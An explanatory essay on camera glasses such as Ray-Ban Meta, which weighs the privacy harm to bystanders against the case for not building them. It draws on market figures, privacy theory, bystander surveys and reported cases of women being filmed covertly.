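# Camera Glasses in Public: What They Cost Bystanders, and Whether That Is Reason Not to Build Them

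## What camera glasses are and what "not building them" could mean

Camera glasses are eyewear with a built-in camera and microphone. Most pairs work with the owner's phone and an AI assistant, and most look like ordinary glasses or sunglasses. Makers and market analysts usually speak of "AI glasses" or "smart glasses", but those terms also cover some products without a camera. The best-selling pairs are Ray-Ban and Oakley models from a partnership between Meta and EssilorLuxottica, which owns both eyewear brands. A bystander is anyone other than the wearer who is within range of the camera or microphone. Bystanders did not choose the product, and critics argue that companies should not build it at all because of the privacy bystanders may lose.

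According to EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026), the current models have a 12-megapixel camera and six microphones, and record video in 3K (sharper than ordinary high definition). Wearers use them to film from their own point of view, make calls, listen to music and translate conversations live. They can also ask Meta's assistant about whatever is in front of them, or log meals by photographing them.

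### Four types, and where the camera is

In *Smart glasses*, a 2026 compendium from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, the privacy authorities of the G7 countries sort smart glasses into four types. Basic models play music and handle phone calls, mostly without AI, and the authorities mention no camera or display for them. Standard models, the most common consumer type, add a voice assistant and can have a camera. Augmented reality models add a screen that shows the wearer messages, notifications or video. Mixed reality models also place virtual objects in three dimensions among the real ones.

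The camera and the display are therefore separate design choices. A maker can sell a camera with no display, as Meta mostly does, or a display with no camera, as Intel planned with its Vaunt glasses before shutting the project down. AR glasses, meaning camera glasses that also show information in the wearer's field of view, get much of the publicity but make up little of the market. Tang (2026) of the research firm Counterpoint, in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, put models without a display at 96% of all AI glasses shipped in the first half of 2026. The display also matters less to a bystander than the camera, because glasses can hide a camera equally well with or without a display.

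### One photo and one question

Suppose a wearer in a café photographs her lunch. She presses a button on the frame or gives a spoken command. The recording light comes on, a small lamp on the frame meant to tell bystanders that the camera is capturing. The glasses store the picture in their own memory, which on the Ray-Ban Meta holds 32 gigabytes. An app on her phone then copies it over wirelessly, along with the time she took it and, depending on her settings, possibly the place. If she posts nothing and has not switched on any sharing with the company, the picture can stay on those two devices.

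Now suppose she looks at the menu and asks the assistant to translate it. The microphones pick up her question and any other voice close enough to hear, and the camera takes a still image. The phone sends the audio and image to the company's servers, where an AI model generates a reply. The reply comes back through the phone and plays from small speakers in the frame. In this case, the company has received a copy of the scene, which includes the man at the next table if he was in view.

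The glasses capture images and sound, and the G7 authorities point out that such devices also carry GPS, accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure position and movement. The phone stores the imported files and links them to the wearer's account. The servers receive the image and the question and produce the answer. Company policy and settings that the wearer only partly controls determine what happens to the material after that, including whether the company's contractors look at it. Marc Schuilenburg, a professor of digital surveillance in Rotterdam, describes one such setting in Erasmus Magazine's *With gadgets like Meta Glasses, we pay to be surveilled*. Meta asks wearers to share data to improve the product, and they must agree before they can use certain features, such as sending photos to friends by voice.

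Identifying the man at the next table would take software that neither example includes. The software first computes a faceprint, a string of numbers derived from an image of a face and used to recognise that face again. It then compares the faceprint with a gallery of stored faceprints. The camera supplies only the image, and the matching could run on the wearer's phone or a company's server. Someone still has to write the matching software and assemble a gallery with names attached. A maker can therefore decide whether to include that software separately from deciding whether to sell the camera.

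### From Google Glass to the present models

Google released its Glass headset to early buyers in 2013 for $1,500. Glass had a camera and a small display, and it looked unlike anything else people wore on their faces. The public reaction was hostile, partly because of the camera. Google ended retail sales in January 2015 and turned to business customers in 2017.

Meta, then called Facebook, took the opposite approach to appearance. In September 2021 it launched Ray-Ban Stories with EssilorLuxottica, putting two 5-megapixel cameras inside a familiar sunglasses frame. The Ray-Ban Meta followed in October 2023 with a better camera, livestreaming and the Meta AI assistant, and an update in April 2024 let the assistant answer questions about what the camera saw. Oakley models for athletes arrived in 2025. That September Meta released the Meta Ray-Ban Display, a $799 pair with a small colour screen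 in the right lens and a wristband that reads muscle signals, so the wearer can control the glasses with slight hand movements. In spring 2026 the partners added slimmer frames for people who need prescription lenses and so might wear the camera from morning to night. ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica et Meta dégainent de nouveaux modèles de lunettes connectées* (2026) reported that they presented further models on 23 September.

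Other companies are preparing competing products. On 12 November, Izadi (2026) announced Google's return to the field in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*. Samsung engineered the glasses, which have a 12-megapixel camera, Google's Gemini assistant and frames by Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. They start at $395 and go on sale on 10 December, according to Mehta (2026) in *You can finally pre-order Samsung's smart glasses with Android XR*. Rutherford (2026), who tried these first models, noted in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance* that they have no display. The research firm IDC (2026) also expects new products from Snap and a growing number of Chinese makers. Apple reportedly plans to show a wearable device next June, according to the Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law*.

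### How many pairs are in circulation

Writers often misread the most frequently cited sales figure, seven million. Erasmus Magazine gives "around seven million" as the number sold worldwide since 2023, but EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) reports more than seven million pairs sold in 2025 alone. The company's *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025) put sales of the Ray-Ban Meta since launch at two million. Together, the two company figures give more than nine million by the end of 2025.

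Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1, Meta takes 80%* reports the newest count, from the research firm Omdia. Omdia estimates that 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 and that Meta accounted for over 80% of them, or at least 3.4 million pairs. Those pairs bring Meta's total to roughly 12 million by the middle of 2026. The sum is rough because it mixes pairs sold with pairs shipped to shops and leaves out the 2021 Ray-Ban Stories. It also doesn't show how many pairs go unused.

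Growth is harder to pin down than the total because the research firms disagree. Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026) reports Omdia's estimate that all makers shipped 8.7 million pairs in 2025. Omdia's figure of 4.2 million for the first half of 2026 therefore implies a sharp fall from the second half of 2025, which included the Christmas season. *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026) cites Counterpoint figures in which shipments of glasses without a display rose 22% between the same two half-years. IDC's count is higher, at 3.547 million units in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026), probably because its "smart eyewear" category is wider.

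EssilorLuxottica's accounts suggest that demand has cooled. Its revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter, but *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports that revenue from all its wearables rose 20% in the third. The third-quarter figure includes Nuance Audio hearing glasses, so the two are not strictly comparable. But Reuters, in KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, also reported a slowdown in the Meta models and said privacy was among the concerns that had weighed on the company's shares.

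### The person who accepted nothing

Wearers have at least a formal say in what happens to their data. They buy the product, accept the terms, see the settings, and can delete a photo or return the glasses. A man at the next table in a café has none of these options. He has no account, so he receives no notice, and the wearer's settings govern his image.

The G7 authorities say that bystanders may not know camera glasses are recording, because the wearer doesn't have to raise a phone. They add that asking everyone in the background of a recording for consent can be practically impossible. They also note that many countries give people the right to see, correct or erase data about themselves, but people won't think to use that right if they don't know the data exists.

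The wearer's consent can be weak too. The same authorities question it where a company bundles it with general terms or makes it a condition of using the device, which is close to what Schuilenburg describes. The wearer then has a weak choice, but that is still more than the bystander has. Defenders of the glasses can also reply that strangers have appeared in one another's holiday photos without being asked for as long as people have carried cameras. Whether camera glasses differ from phones in kind or only in degree depends on scale, visibility and what happens to the footage.

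### Five decisions inside one demand

"Do not build it" can mean several things, and the people who could act on it have different powers.

| Decision | What it means | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Nobody builds or sells camera glasses for general use | A company, for its own products; a legislature, for a whole market; a regulator only where a statute gives it that power |
| Halt in current form | No sales until the maker fixes named faults, such as a recording light that a sticker can cover | A company; a regulator, if the fault breaks existing law; a legislature, by setting a design standard |
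| Feature refusal | The glasses go on sale without a particular capability, such as face recognition | A company, sometimes a single product team; a regulator or legislature, by prohibiting the capability |
| Sale with rules on use | The glasses go on sale, with limits on where and how people use them | A legislature; a regulator within its remit; courts, schools, employers and owners of premises; a company, through its terms |
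| Unrestricted sale | Nothing applies beyond the general law | A company, for as long as no public body steps in |

An employee cannot make any of these decisions for the company. An engineer can refuse to work on the product or on one of its features, argue against it internally, or resign. The company can usually give the work to someone else, so refusing is most likely to change the outcome when a small team controls one capability, and least likely when the question is whether the company should be in the business at all.

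Google's withdrawal of Glass from ordinary consumers in 2015 is the nearest thing to a test of a company halt. The halt applied only to Google and lasted only until Google changed its mind, and in the meantime Meta built the market. A legislature can bind every seller within its borders. A Pennsylvania bill, H.B. 2603, would require a visible recording indicator on all smart glasses made, sold or used in the state, which would halt any model without one in its current form. The Atlantic Council objects that the bill does nothing about people who remove the light.

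Feature refusal has a similar weakness once the camera is in someone's hands. Google blocked face recognition apps on Glass, and in 2013 the programmer Stephen Balaban got round the block by writing his own operating system for Glass. Most wearers lack the skill to do that, so the block still had some effect. Always-on sensing, which may well prove as contentious as face recognition, is the continuous use of the camera or microphone by software, without a separate command for each capture. A company could decline to offer it and still sell glasses that film on command.

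Some places already have rules on use. New York has banned smart glasses from its courts, as have courts in Philadelphia, and the G7 authorities mention exam rooms with their own rules. The CNIL has so far mainly given wearers advice, such as to switch the glasses off wherever mobile phones are prohibited.

These decisions require different amounts of argument. Evidence that bystanders miss the recording light, or that wearers can cover it, supports halting the glasses in their current form. To justify a full halt, a critic also has to show that no redesign, omitted feature or rule on use would reduce the harm to an acceptable level. A critic who asks only one company to halt must also show that its halt would do some good while its rivals keep selling.

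## Stating the argument for a halt, premise by premise

Critics of camera glasses rarely set out their case as a formal argument, and many stop short of asking companies not to build the product. Written out in full, the case for a full halt has five premises:

1. People keep a real privacy interest when they are in public.
2. Camera glasses damage that interest more than phones and fixed cameras do.
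3. Bystanders cannot notice the capture, refuse it or undo it.
4. Design, law and social norms cannot reduce the damage enough.
5. The benefits of the glasses do not outweigh the damage that remains.

Therefore, companies should not build camera glasses for general use.

The conclusion also relies on a moral rule that critics usually leave unstated. The rule is roughly that nobody should sell a product if it harms people who never agreed to it, the harm exceeds the benefit, and nobody can prevent the harm. Many people would accept that rule. Someone who thinks other people's convenience can never outweigh privacy would not need the fifth premise, and someone who thinks adults may record whatever they can see would reject the first premise.

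Each premise needs different evidence. The first is a matter for philosophy and law. The second requires comparing the glasses with the cameras people already live with, then establishing how many bystanders they affect and how. The third concerns whether bystanders can notice the capture, which depends mostly on the recording light, and whether they can undo it, which depends on where the footage goes. The fourth could fail if makers can leave out face recognition, if existing law already reaches the worst uses, or if venues and ordinary manners can keep the glasses in check. Testing the fifth requires working out what people would lose without the glasses, including blind people who use them to find things.

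### How the advocates put it

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, made its case in March 2026 as advice to shoppers, in *Think Twice Before Buying or Using Meta's Ray-Bans* (Klosowski, 2026). Klosowski responds to the common argument that phones can film people too and that this has never been a problem. He replies that people usually notice someone holding up a phone, whereas makers design the glasses to look like ordinary eyewear, and apart from a small light they are "invisible to those being recorded". The glasses also make it much easier to record all day, and a wearer who does so may catch a stranger typing a passcode in a coffee shop or someone's bank details at a cash machine. Klosowski accepts that people expect less privacy in public, but he denies that this makes it "suddenly okay to catalog and identify everyone". Bystanders who notice the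 camera can do little except ask the wearer to leave them out, which can easily become a confrontation.

The EFF does not conclude that nobody should make the glasses. Klosowski describes good uses, such as tattoo artists filming their work with the client's permission. He advises owners to choose a purpose and keep to it, and to consider blurring strangers before uploading footage. His only absolute objection is to face recognition, which he says would "obliterate the privacy of everyone". In effect, the EFF asserts the first three premises but, for glasses without face recognition, does not take up the last two.

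Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, took a harder line on the Ray-Ban Stories of 2021. *Why you shouldn't buy Facebook Ray-Ban smart glasses* asks readers to imagine a stranger on a beach filming them in their swimsuit with a phone. Access Now argues that having to point a camera at someone makes such filming less common, and that the glasses remove this obstacle. It calls them "wearable surveillance cameras", says they join a network that already includes doorbells and lamp posts, and expects marginalised communities to suffer most.

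Access Now also took part in a Facebook design workshop on the glasses in May 2020, and says the company ignored its top recommendation, to prioritise alerting bystanders. Its article suggests a red light, a loud beep before recording, or a frame that nobody could mistake for normal Ray-Bans. Access Now presumably thinks one of these fixes might work, so its case supports halting the glasses in their current form better than halting them altogether. It asked people not to buy the glasses, but did not ask companies to stop making them.

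In July 2026 the Oxford researcher Janusz Swierczynski argued in *Meta glasses' privacy protections neglect those being watched* that Meta's safeguards focus on the wearer and overlook the people the wearer records. US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey told Mark Zuckerberg in October that the company had launched a product "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a coordinated EU position, citing gaps in the protection of bystanders among other risks (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission acknowledged that the glasses need safeguards but expressed confidence in the existing rules.

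### Whether anyone has privacy in a public place

The oldest objection to the first premise is that people who go out in public give up their privacy over whatever others can see. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, calls this the "knock-down" argument because philosophers and judges have so often treated it as final. In her example, someone who wears a red sweater downtown can't expect other people to look away, forget it or keep quiet about it. Requiring them to do so would restrict their freedom to observe and speak. On this view, recording the sweater differs from remembering it only in being more reliable.

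American courts have mostly agreed. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger collect several of the rulings in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015). The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements. It also allowed police to look for marijuana plants, without a warrant, from an aircraft 1,000 feet above a house. In 1994 an Ohio appeals court ruled that young women in bikinis had no right of privacy at a public beach. Access Now uses a similar example but reaches the opposite conclusion.

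Filming in public can also do a lot of good. Anderson's *The Mythical Right to Obscurity* starts with people in several American states whom police arrested under state wiretapping laws after they filmed police misconduct and put the videos online. The police were claiming privacy for something they had done in public, and a legal right strong enough to protect a bystander from a camera might have protected the officers too. Journalists rely on the same freedom when they photograph demonstrations. According to Hartzog and Selinger, Anderson also argues that advocates of privacy in public overstate the harm of exposure and understate its benefits. Other critics add that American free speech law leaves little room to restrict the sharing of true information.

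Nissenbaum accepts that people may look at the sweater, but argues that this doesn't settle what anyone may do with the information afterwards. Every setting has norms about what information belongs there and where it may go. People tell a doctor their symptoms and a bank their income, but they would object if the bank received their symptoms. Privacy is preserved as long as information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. She calls this contextual integrity, and it applies in the street as much as at home. In later work, Nissenbaum described each flow of information by five features: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

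A woman on a train tells a friend that her marriage is ending. She is both the sender and the subject of the information, and her friend is the recipient. Nearby passengers may overhear, but manners require them to pretend they haven't, and by evening they will have forgotten most of it. A man across the aisle is filming the view from the window for his family with camera glasses, and the microphones pick up her voice. Now he is a sender too, and his family are recipients. The terms have also changed, because the woman accepted the risk that a few passengers would half hear her, but not that strangers could replay what she said.

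The breach alone does not prove that the man did wrong. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), summarises the method in two steps. The first is to find an established setting that resembles the new one and check whether the flow of information follows its norms. If it doesn't, the second is to ask whether the flow still serves the purposes of the setting, or wider moral and political values. The man's family wanted the view, and he could delete the sound without spoiling it, so nothing justifies sending them the woman's voice. Had he filmed a guard assaulting a passenger, the recording would have served everyone's safety on the train, and capturing the voice in the background would have been a minor harm by comparison. Contextual integrity therefore gives reasons against particular uses of the glasses but doesn't rule out making them.

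The method has a weakness that matters for camera glasses, because the result depends on which familiar setting one chooses for comparison. In *Bystander Privacy* (2025), Meta describes saving photos from the glasses as "just like using a smartphone camera". A critic would compare the glasses with a hidden camera and reach a different conclusion. Diamantis expects that the corporate side, with more money and experience, would tend to win such disputes in court.

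Nissenbaum herself raised another difficulty in 1998. If the norms are only habits, people will get used to the new practice and the objection will no longer hold. Her answer draws on the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that people need control over who knows what to have different kinds of relationship with an employer, a doctor and a child. Some norms therefore protect something valuable even after people are used to seeing them broken. She did not claim to have a complete theory of which norms these are.

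### What obscurity protects

Hartzog and Selinger approach the same problem by considering how much effort it takes to find information. Information that is hard to find or understand is fairly safe, because most people give up when the search takes more effort than the answer is worth. They call this protection obscurity. It comes in degrees and won't stop a determined searcher. The US Supreme Court recognised it in 1989, when it held that freedom of information law did not require the federal government to hand over compiled criminal records, even though anyone could still look for the details in courthouse files.

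Suppose a man walks out of an addiction clinic at noon. Dozens of people see him, but the next day hardly any of them could say who he was. Nissenbaum illustrates this with a detective novel in which a suspect was jogging in Central Park at the time of the murder. Hundreds of people saw him, but he had no alibi. Hartzog and Selinger list four conditions that make information easy to discover online: a search engine can find it, nothing restricts access to it, it identifies the person, and a reader can understand it. If any condition is missing, the person keeps some obscurity.

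A passer-by in camera glasses could remove the man's obscurity in stages. If she films the street and keeps the clip on her phone, she has a record of a moment that would otherwise have vanished, but a stranger still can't find it. If she posts it publicly, anyone can watch it, and viewers would know from the clinic's sign in the shot what the man was doing there. Face recognition could supply his name, and a search for the name might then bring up the clip. Most of the damage comes from the later stages, which depend on what the wearer and the software do with the clip.

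Hartzog and Selinger do think the first stage can be a wrong in itself. They give the example of covert sexual photographs of women in public, where they say the harm is "the fixation of a moment otherwise destined to be fleeting and forgotten". But they were writing about government surveillance. A private person with a camera has free speech rights that a police force lacks, so their argument is weaker against an individual wearer than against the state.

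The first premise holds in a modest form. People have an interest in not being filmed, but a stronger interest can outweigh it. The officers in Anderson's cases may have had some interest in avoiding the camera, but they were using public power, and the public had better reason to see how. People don't lose the interest entirely by being in public. The legal scholar Julie Cohen explains that they expect to be visible to others who are present but can still have an interest in limiting their exposure beyond that. The interest is trivial if the camera records someone's sweater and serious if it records a visit to a clinic. Anderson's argument is strong against a law banning filming in public but weaker against a halt to one product, because witnesses would still have their phones, though glasses might help when an officer orders people to put the phones away.

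### Phones and fixed cameras already do this

If people have an interest in privacy in public, phones and security cameras already damage it, and few people propose to stop making those. *Seeing past the cool*, a Brookings commentary on Ray-Ban Stories, puts the number of photographs taken on smartphones at more than a billion a day. Camera glasses are still rare by comparison. Anyone who wants to film a stranger secretly can hold a phone as if reading a message. The commentary also points out that Kodak's portable camera caused a similar outcry in the late nineteenth century, and that Louis Brandeis and Samuel Warren responded with an article on the right to privacy. During the twentieth century people largely stopped worrying about cameras. Critics who single out the glasses have to show what is different about them.

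| | Phone | Fixed camera | Camera glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the act | Usually obvious, because the holder raises and points it, though a careful person can hide it | The camera may be in plain view, but people can't tell when it is recording | The frame looks like ordinary eyewear, and a small light marks photos, video and livestreams |
| Duration | Usually seconds or minutes | All day, in one place | Clips on command, from a device that someone may wear all day |
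| Angle | Wherever the holder points it | Usually from above, over a set area | Eye level, often close and face to face |
| Effort | Take it out, open the camera, aim | None once someone has installed it | Press a button or speak |
| Who holds the data | The owner, and a cloud company if the owner backs up photos | The operator, such as a shop or a public body | The wearer, perhaps a cloud company, and the maker if the wearer uses AI or cloud features |

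The objection is strongest on duration. A shop's camera can record every customer from opening to closing, which no wearer does at present. Fixed cameras also come closer to the danger that worried Nissenbaum most, that separate sightings will be combined. In her example, one stranger sees a man buying three cases of wine, another overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a third notices him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each sighting is harmless on its own. An operator with many cameras could combine them, but individual wearers who keep their clips on their own phones could not.

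Critics of camera glasses who tolerate security cameras therefore need to explain why they treat the two differently. Nissenbaum doesn't have this problem, because she argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that public surveillance, including video monitoring, violates a right to privacy. Access Now doesn't either, because it also objects to doorbells and lamp posts with cameras.

A photograph, such as one of the man leaving the clinic, also does the same harm whether it came from a phone or a pair of glasses. The glasses change little for a determined voyeur, who already has ways to film people and will accept some inconvenience.

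The objection fails for casual recording. Hartzog and Selinger argue that even small amounts of effort stop people who are only mildly interested. Filming a stranger with a phone takes a few seconds and some nerve, because the stranger can see it and complain. With glasses it takes a tap, and the stranger probably won't know. The risk of a complaint probably deters people more than the lost seconds do. The Brookings piece describes a man in Google Glass stepping into a lift in 2014 and its author asking him, "Are you shooting us now?" The odd-looking headset prompted the question, and a pair of Ray-Bans would not have.

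Meta's answer, given to the BBC by its spokesman Tracy Clayton, is that "the onus is ultimately on individual people" not to misuse the glasses. The Next Web (2026), reporting this, objected that the norms against pointing a camera at a stranger no longer hold when the camera is in an ordinary-looking pair of sunglasses. The objection is a good one, because disapproval from people nearby is part of what stops people from filming strangers with their phones, and bystanders can't disapprove of a camera they haven't noticed.

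AI features add to the difference between the glasses and a phone. On newer models the recording light comes on when the wearer takes a photo, records a video or streams, but it stays off when the camera only captures an image so the assistant can answer a question. Meta reasons that people would stop noticing a light that blinked all the time, and that bystanders care most about pictures someone means to keep. It says it takes steps such as removing key identifying information from the images used for AI features. A phone's assistant can also answer questions about a picture without a recording light coming on, but the owner has to point the phone at the scene.

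People also wear the glasses in places that fixed cameras don't cover, such as a friend's kitchen. Klosowski worries that wearers will forget to switch them off before entering a bathroom. People take phones into bathrooms too, but a phone can't film from inside a pocket.

The case is less clear on who holds the data. A wearer who takes a photo and shares nothing with the company is much like someone with a phone, but one who asks the assistant about a scene sends the company a copy of it. Because Meta dominates the market, it could receive scenes from millions of wearers and combine sightings of the same person more easily than any single wearer could. Neither the EFF nor Access Now offers evidence that Meta does this with bystanders. Klosowski says the company seems to try to blur faces in footage that its workers label, though not always reliably.

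The camera and microphone matter most to bystanders, and extra sensors make less difference to them than one might expect. *Speculative Privacy Concerns About AR Glasses Data Collection* (Gallardo, Choy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes AR glasses from phones by their combination of form, functions and sensors. But several of the measurements it considers for future glasses, such as eye movement, heart rate and brain waves, concern the wearer.

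The second premise is therefore true of casual, close-range recording when the glasses are compared with phones. Compared with fixed cameras, it is false on duration and, for now, probably on combining sightings too. The total harm the glasses add depends on how many wearers record strangers and what happens to the footage. Much of the difference from phones would disappear if bystanders could tell when the glasses were recording as easily as they notice a raised phone.

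## Measuring how many bystanders are affected and how

The harm camera glasses do depends partly on how often people come near them. Hardly anyone could recall how often that happens, but a rough estimate needs only the share of people who wear the glasses, s, and the number of strangers someone passes, k.

The chance that any one stranger is not a wearer is 1 − s. If each stranger is an independent draw from the same population, the chance that none of k strangers is a wearer is (1 − s)^k. The chance of passing at least one wearer is therefore:

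1 − (1 − s)^k

If the seven million pairs sold in 2025 were spread evenly over eight billion people, s would be 0.0875%. Someone who passes 100 strangers would then have about an 8% chance of passing at least one wearer, and someone who passes 1,000, perhaps in a large railway station, would have about a 58% chance.

| Share of people wearing the glasses | Passing 100 strangers | Passing 1,000 strangers |
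|---|---|---|
| 0.0875% (pairs sold in 2025, spread over the world) | 8% | 58% |
| 0.15% (Meta's total of roughly 12 million pairs by mid-2026, spread over the world) | 14% | 78% |
| 1% (French adults who own a pair) | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The last row uses a survey for France's CNIL, in which 1% of adults already owned a pair (Biéri 2026, *How do the French view smart glasses?*). That is about 21 people out of 2,128, so the true share could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. The chance of passing a wearer among 100 strangers would then be 39% or 78%.

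Owners also cluster by region and demographic group. YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026) cites Counterpoint's regional figures for the first half of 2026, in which North America took half of shipments and Western Europe 28%. In the French survey, 25% of men aged 18 to 24 had tried the glasses, against 1% of women aged 65 and over. Clustering lowers the average chance of an encounter but raises it for some people. Suppose 2% of people wear the glasses in a city's centre and nobody does in its suburbs, and that equal numbers live in each, so that 1% of the city wears them overall. Someone who passes 100 strangers then has an 87% chance of passing at least one wearer in the centre and no chance in the suburbs. The average is 43%, compared with 63% if wearers were spread evenly across the city.

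Every share in the table is probably too high because it is based on pairs sold, and some of those sit in drawers or have been replaced by newer pairs.

Estimates of how many bystanders are affected depend most on whether they count everyone wearing the glasses or only those recording. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), by Wang, Peng and colleagues, one experienced wearer says her glasses can record four ten-minute videos before the battery dies. An owner who used a full charge on filming every day would record for 40 minutes out of 16 waking hours, or about 4% of the time. If 1% of people own the glasses and all of them film that much, someone who walks past 100 strangers has a 63% chance of passing an owner and about a 4% chance of passing one who is recording. Most owners presumably film far less. If they film for four minutes a day, the chance of passing one who is recording falls to 0.4% for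 a single walk, but reaches about 78% over a year of daily walks. Even then, the bystander may be out of shot or only a blur in the background. These estimates also leave out the still images that the camera takes to answer a wearer's question.

### What bystanders say they mind

*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) describes the first field test of reactions to camera glasses, conducted over 12 sessions in eight Seattle cafés in the spring and summer of 2013. One researcher sat working in a pair of video glasses with a dummy camera attached while another interviewed people nearby. Of the 31 people interviewed, 16 were indifferent to being near such a device, 12 disliked the idea and one liked it. Ten thought recording with the glasses was much like recording with a phone, and eight thought it was different. Several expected cameras to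 record them in public anyway. Still, 17 wanted a wearer to ask permission before recording them.

Eleven of the 31 people interviewed had not noticed the glasses, although the interviewers had mostly approached people who seemed likely to have noticed them. Denning and colleagues treated their counts as rough and warned that opinions might shift once the glasses were no longer a novelty. One man they interviewed expected that people would be "clued in" if the glasses became popular. Camera glasses have since become popular, but in frames that look like ordinary glasses, which makes his prediction less likely to come true.

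Later studies have used larger samples, covered more settings and included wearers' experiences. According to *Black Mirror?* (2026), which briefly reviews this research, wearers say they feel uncomfortable recording around strangers and are unsure where the glasses are appropriate.

The CNIL's survey is the best guide to opinion across a whole country. *Les Français et les lunettes connectées* (Potéreau and Gouttefangeas, 2026) gives the questions and results. The polling firm Toluna Harris questioned 2,128 adults online from 22 to 29 January 2026, and matched the sample to the French population by sex, age, occupation, region and size of town. The margin of error is about two percentage points for most questions.

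The most widely reported result is that 67% see the glasses as a threat to privacy. The statement they agreed with was that the glasses "represent a problem" of intrusion into people's private lives; 14% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. The pollsters had added examples to the statement, including photos taken without consent and surveillance, which make it hard to disagree with. Earlier in the questionnaire, they asked everyone who knew of the glasses to say whatever came to mind, and only 2% mentioned privacy. This suggests that most people in France agree there is a privacy problem when someone describes it to them, but few think of it unprompted.

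Answers about concrete situations are more useful. Most respondents (86%) said they would mind if someone photographed or filmed them with the glasses without telling them, and 57% were definite about it. Some 81% thought glasses carried a higher risk of non-consensual pictures than smartphones. When asked to choose reactions to a nearby wearer, 41% picked wariness, 30% curiosity and 24% unease. Women were more likely than the population as a whole to choose at least one negative reaction (64% against 58%), while 64% of men under 35 chose at least one positive one.

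In the survey, 36% of respondents wanted to own a pair of the glasses and 86% would mind if a wearer filmed them unawares, so at least 22% held both views. Among those who wanted a pair, 91% expected to take photos or videos with it.

### Where wearers and bystanders disagree

Wang and colleagues measured how much the views of bystanders and wearers differ. They surveyed 525 people in mainland China, with 293 bystanders recruited through university mailing lists and 232 current or potential wearers recruited through enthusiast groups and brand forums. Both groups read the same six scenes, each from its own perspective, and answered on seven-point scales. In the scenes, a wearer films a travel video in the street with companions, shops in a mall, records a meeting with colleagues, attends a hospital consultation, films friends at a party, or records a workout at a gym.

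On average, wearers rated recording as reasonable in every scene, from 5.92 in the street down to 4.17 in the gym, just above the neutral point of 4. Bystanders' concern about their privacy averaged 5.07 and wearers' concern about affecting other people averaged 4.59, a modest gap of about half a point. The gap was widest at the party (0.79) and in the mall (0.72), and was not significant in the hospital or the meeting room. Wearers seem to understand that a hospital is sensitive but to underrate how much a friend at a party might object.

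Wang and colleagues also asked about ten things a wearer could offer, such as an explanation of why they were filming, blurred faces or automatic deletion. Across all six scenes, the groups differed significantly on only two of the ten. Bystanders wanted tighter control over sharing and a request for consent before filming more than wearers were willing to offer them. In the gym, the gap on sharing was more than one point. The two groups therefore disagree most about whether the bystander gets a say in the recording. In later interviews, one wearer objected to warning signals in general, saying, "I know, but can I stop it?"

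For those interviews, the researchers paired ten specialists in human-computer interaction with ten experienced wearers, and both groups rated 12 protective technologies. Software that automatically switches the camera off in sensitive places scored highest for privacy, with 6.8 out of 7 from the specialists and 6.0 from the wearers. A system that requests permission from each bystander's phone also scored well on privacy, but wearers gave it 2.6 for convenience. One wearer pointed out that he might have to ask 100 people at a tourist site.

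The sample limits what can be concluded. More than 80% of participants had a degree, and fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used camera glasses, so many of the answers about willingness came from people imagining themselves as owners. The researchers also overstate one result in their discussion, claiming that concern was nearly two points higher in sensitive settings than in public ones. Their averages rule that out, since the highest for any scene was 5.46, in the gym, and the average across all six was 5.07.

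### Men who film the women they approach

The best-documented harm is men covertly filming women with camera glasses and posting the clips online. The association e-Enfance runs France's national helpline for victims of online abuse. In its statement of 8 September, *Filmées à leur insu, humiliées et menacées de mort* (2026), it counted about 20 reports since January from women filmed this way, most of whom named Meta's glasses. YAC News, a campaigning site, put the number at about 30 by late September. e-Enfance (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which a man approaches a girl or woman in a public place, films her without her knowledge and deliberately embarrasses her. He then posts the clip, usually on TikTok, as a prank or street interview, and viewers may mock, insult or threaten her.

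On 22 September, RTL's *Lunettes connectées* (2026) reported that the Paris prosecutor had opened several investigations after complaints from women. According to YAC News, the prosecutor is considering violations of privacy, sexual harassment and, where men touched the women, sexual assault. YAC News also lists arrests in Barcelona in May 2025, in Girona that November and in Hyogo, Japan, on 20 July 2026, and an investigation that Seoul police opened that month. The Brussels Times' *Women unknowingly filmed in Brussels with Meta smart glasses raise concerns* reports that women in Brussels told the broadcaster RTBF about similar encounters.

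Some of the men do this for money. RTBF reported that some of the Brussels footage was allegedly meant to promote "seduction" coaching businesses. Rolland-Calligaro (2026), in *Filmed by Meta's glasses without their knowledge*, reports that members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in June what it could do about the practice. The Paris complaints also allege that men earned money from the clips, according to Tech Times UK's *'Like He Had Betrayed My Confidence'* (2026). In a British case that the BBC reported and Techwalla's *Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* retells, a woman known as Alice learned that a stranger had filmed her only after a friend sent her the link. The video already had more than 40,000 views, and the man who posted it said he would remove it for a fee.

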